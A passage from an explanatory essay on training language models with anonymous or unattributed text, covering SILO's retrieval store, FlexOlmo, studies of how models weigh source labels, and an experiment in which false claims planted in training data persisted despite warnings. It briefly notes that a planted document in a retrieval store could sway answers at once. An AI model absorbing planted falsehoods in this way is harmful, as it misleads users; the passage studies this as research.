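| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
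| Copyrighted books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of all eight kinds of text | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the store closed about 90% of the gap with Pythia, but results varied widely. SILO overtook Pythia on news but closed only 28% of the gap on books. The comparison also favored SILO, because it had a store of similar text for each test while Pythia had none, and adding a store improved Pythia too.

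The store's great advantage is that a developer can delete a document without retraining the model and be certain it will not affect later answers. The system can also show which stored passages contributed to a prediction. It therefore does well on tracing and giving owners control. Min and colleagues caution that the approach reduces legal risk but does not remove it, because the developer still copies and uses the text.

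A store does not by itself check whether a passage is true. SILO's formula adds a contribution from each matching passage it retrieves, so three copies of a false claim can count three times. A planted document could influence answers as soon as it entered the store, but the developer could remove it just as quickly.

SILO is now mainly of historical interest. Commercial assistants routinely search the web while answering, which gives them access to far more text but also to sites such as the Pravda network. *FlexOlmo* (2025) instead lets data owners train separate parts of a model on their own text, and a developer can include or leave out each part when the model runs. Nobody owns anonymous text in the same way, but a developer could train a separate part on it and switch that part off for users who want stricter sourcing. The developer could remove the whole collection this way, but not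 a single bad post.

### Would a model discount anonymous truth?

A model that learned to rely on source labels might ignore anonymous testimony almost as completely as a model trained without it. Schuster and colleagues found that all 13 models they tested preferred a claim with any kind of source, even a random username, to one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then named individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers.

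Some discount is reasonable, and these models had no other basis for choosing because the researchers had invented both versions of each fact. The test also covers only disagreements. If an anonymous post is the only account of an event, a model can use it without choosing between accounts, whereas excluding unattributed text would remove it.

Developers can't reliably discover such preferences by asking the models. When Schuster and colleagues asked them which source was more credible, the answer significantly contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

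Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experiment on learning, as opposed to reading, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases and questions and answers about them. Each definition carried one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

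The team then trained the model on new definitions, all true, some with each tag. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had learned less from the other definitions because earlier ones with the same tag had been unreliable. The difference was small but consistent, and it was greater in larger models.

In a variation, the tags usually but not always indicated correctly whether a definition was true. When they were right often enough, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad one. A model could similarly absorb *The Lancet*'s false paper on autism more than the correct proof on 4chan, though a random tag in a small experiment is very different from a journal's name in trillions of tokens.

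Anonymity alone may not cause the discount. In one of the tests, the model learned more from definitions with a completely new tag than from those with the reliable tag, and the team couldn't explain why. A label such as "author unknown" might therefore do little harm at first, and lead the model to discount a text only if other texts with that label were often wrong. Separate labels for individual forums or pseudonyms would let the model learn from good anonymous sources without discounting them because of bad ones.

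Other evidence suggests that models can discount unreliable text too little. Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026) describes models trained on false claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres gold in 2024. The models treated the claims as true even when the training documents carried a warning that the claims came from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. When specific corrections were added, an average of 40% of answers were still consistent with the false claims. A warning in the text may be less effective than many examples of a source being wrong.

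Removing the labels wouldn't remove the discount either, because writing style also reveals the source. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Steerable by Design* that a model without a label has to infer from the text whether the source is more like Wikipedia or Reddit, and that a few sentences in the style of Reddit can change its predictions. The model may therefore give more weight to a forgery written in an official style than to a witness's account written like a forum post.

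In the worked example, suppose a model undervalues anonymous reports, multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each one when it should multiply them by three. Three independent reports would raise the probability from 10% to only 27%, so the model would lose most of their value, but ten would raise it to 87%. If the model excluded anonymous reports, the probability would stay at 10% no matter how many there were.
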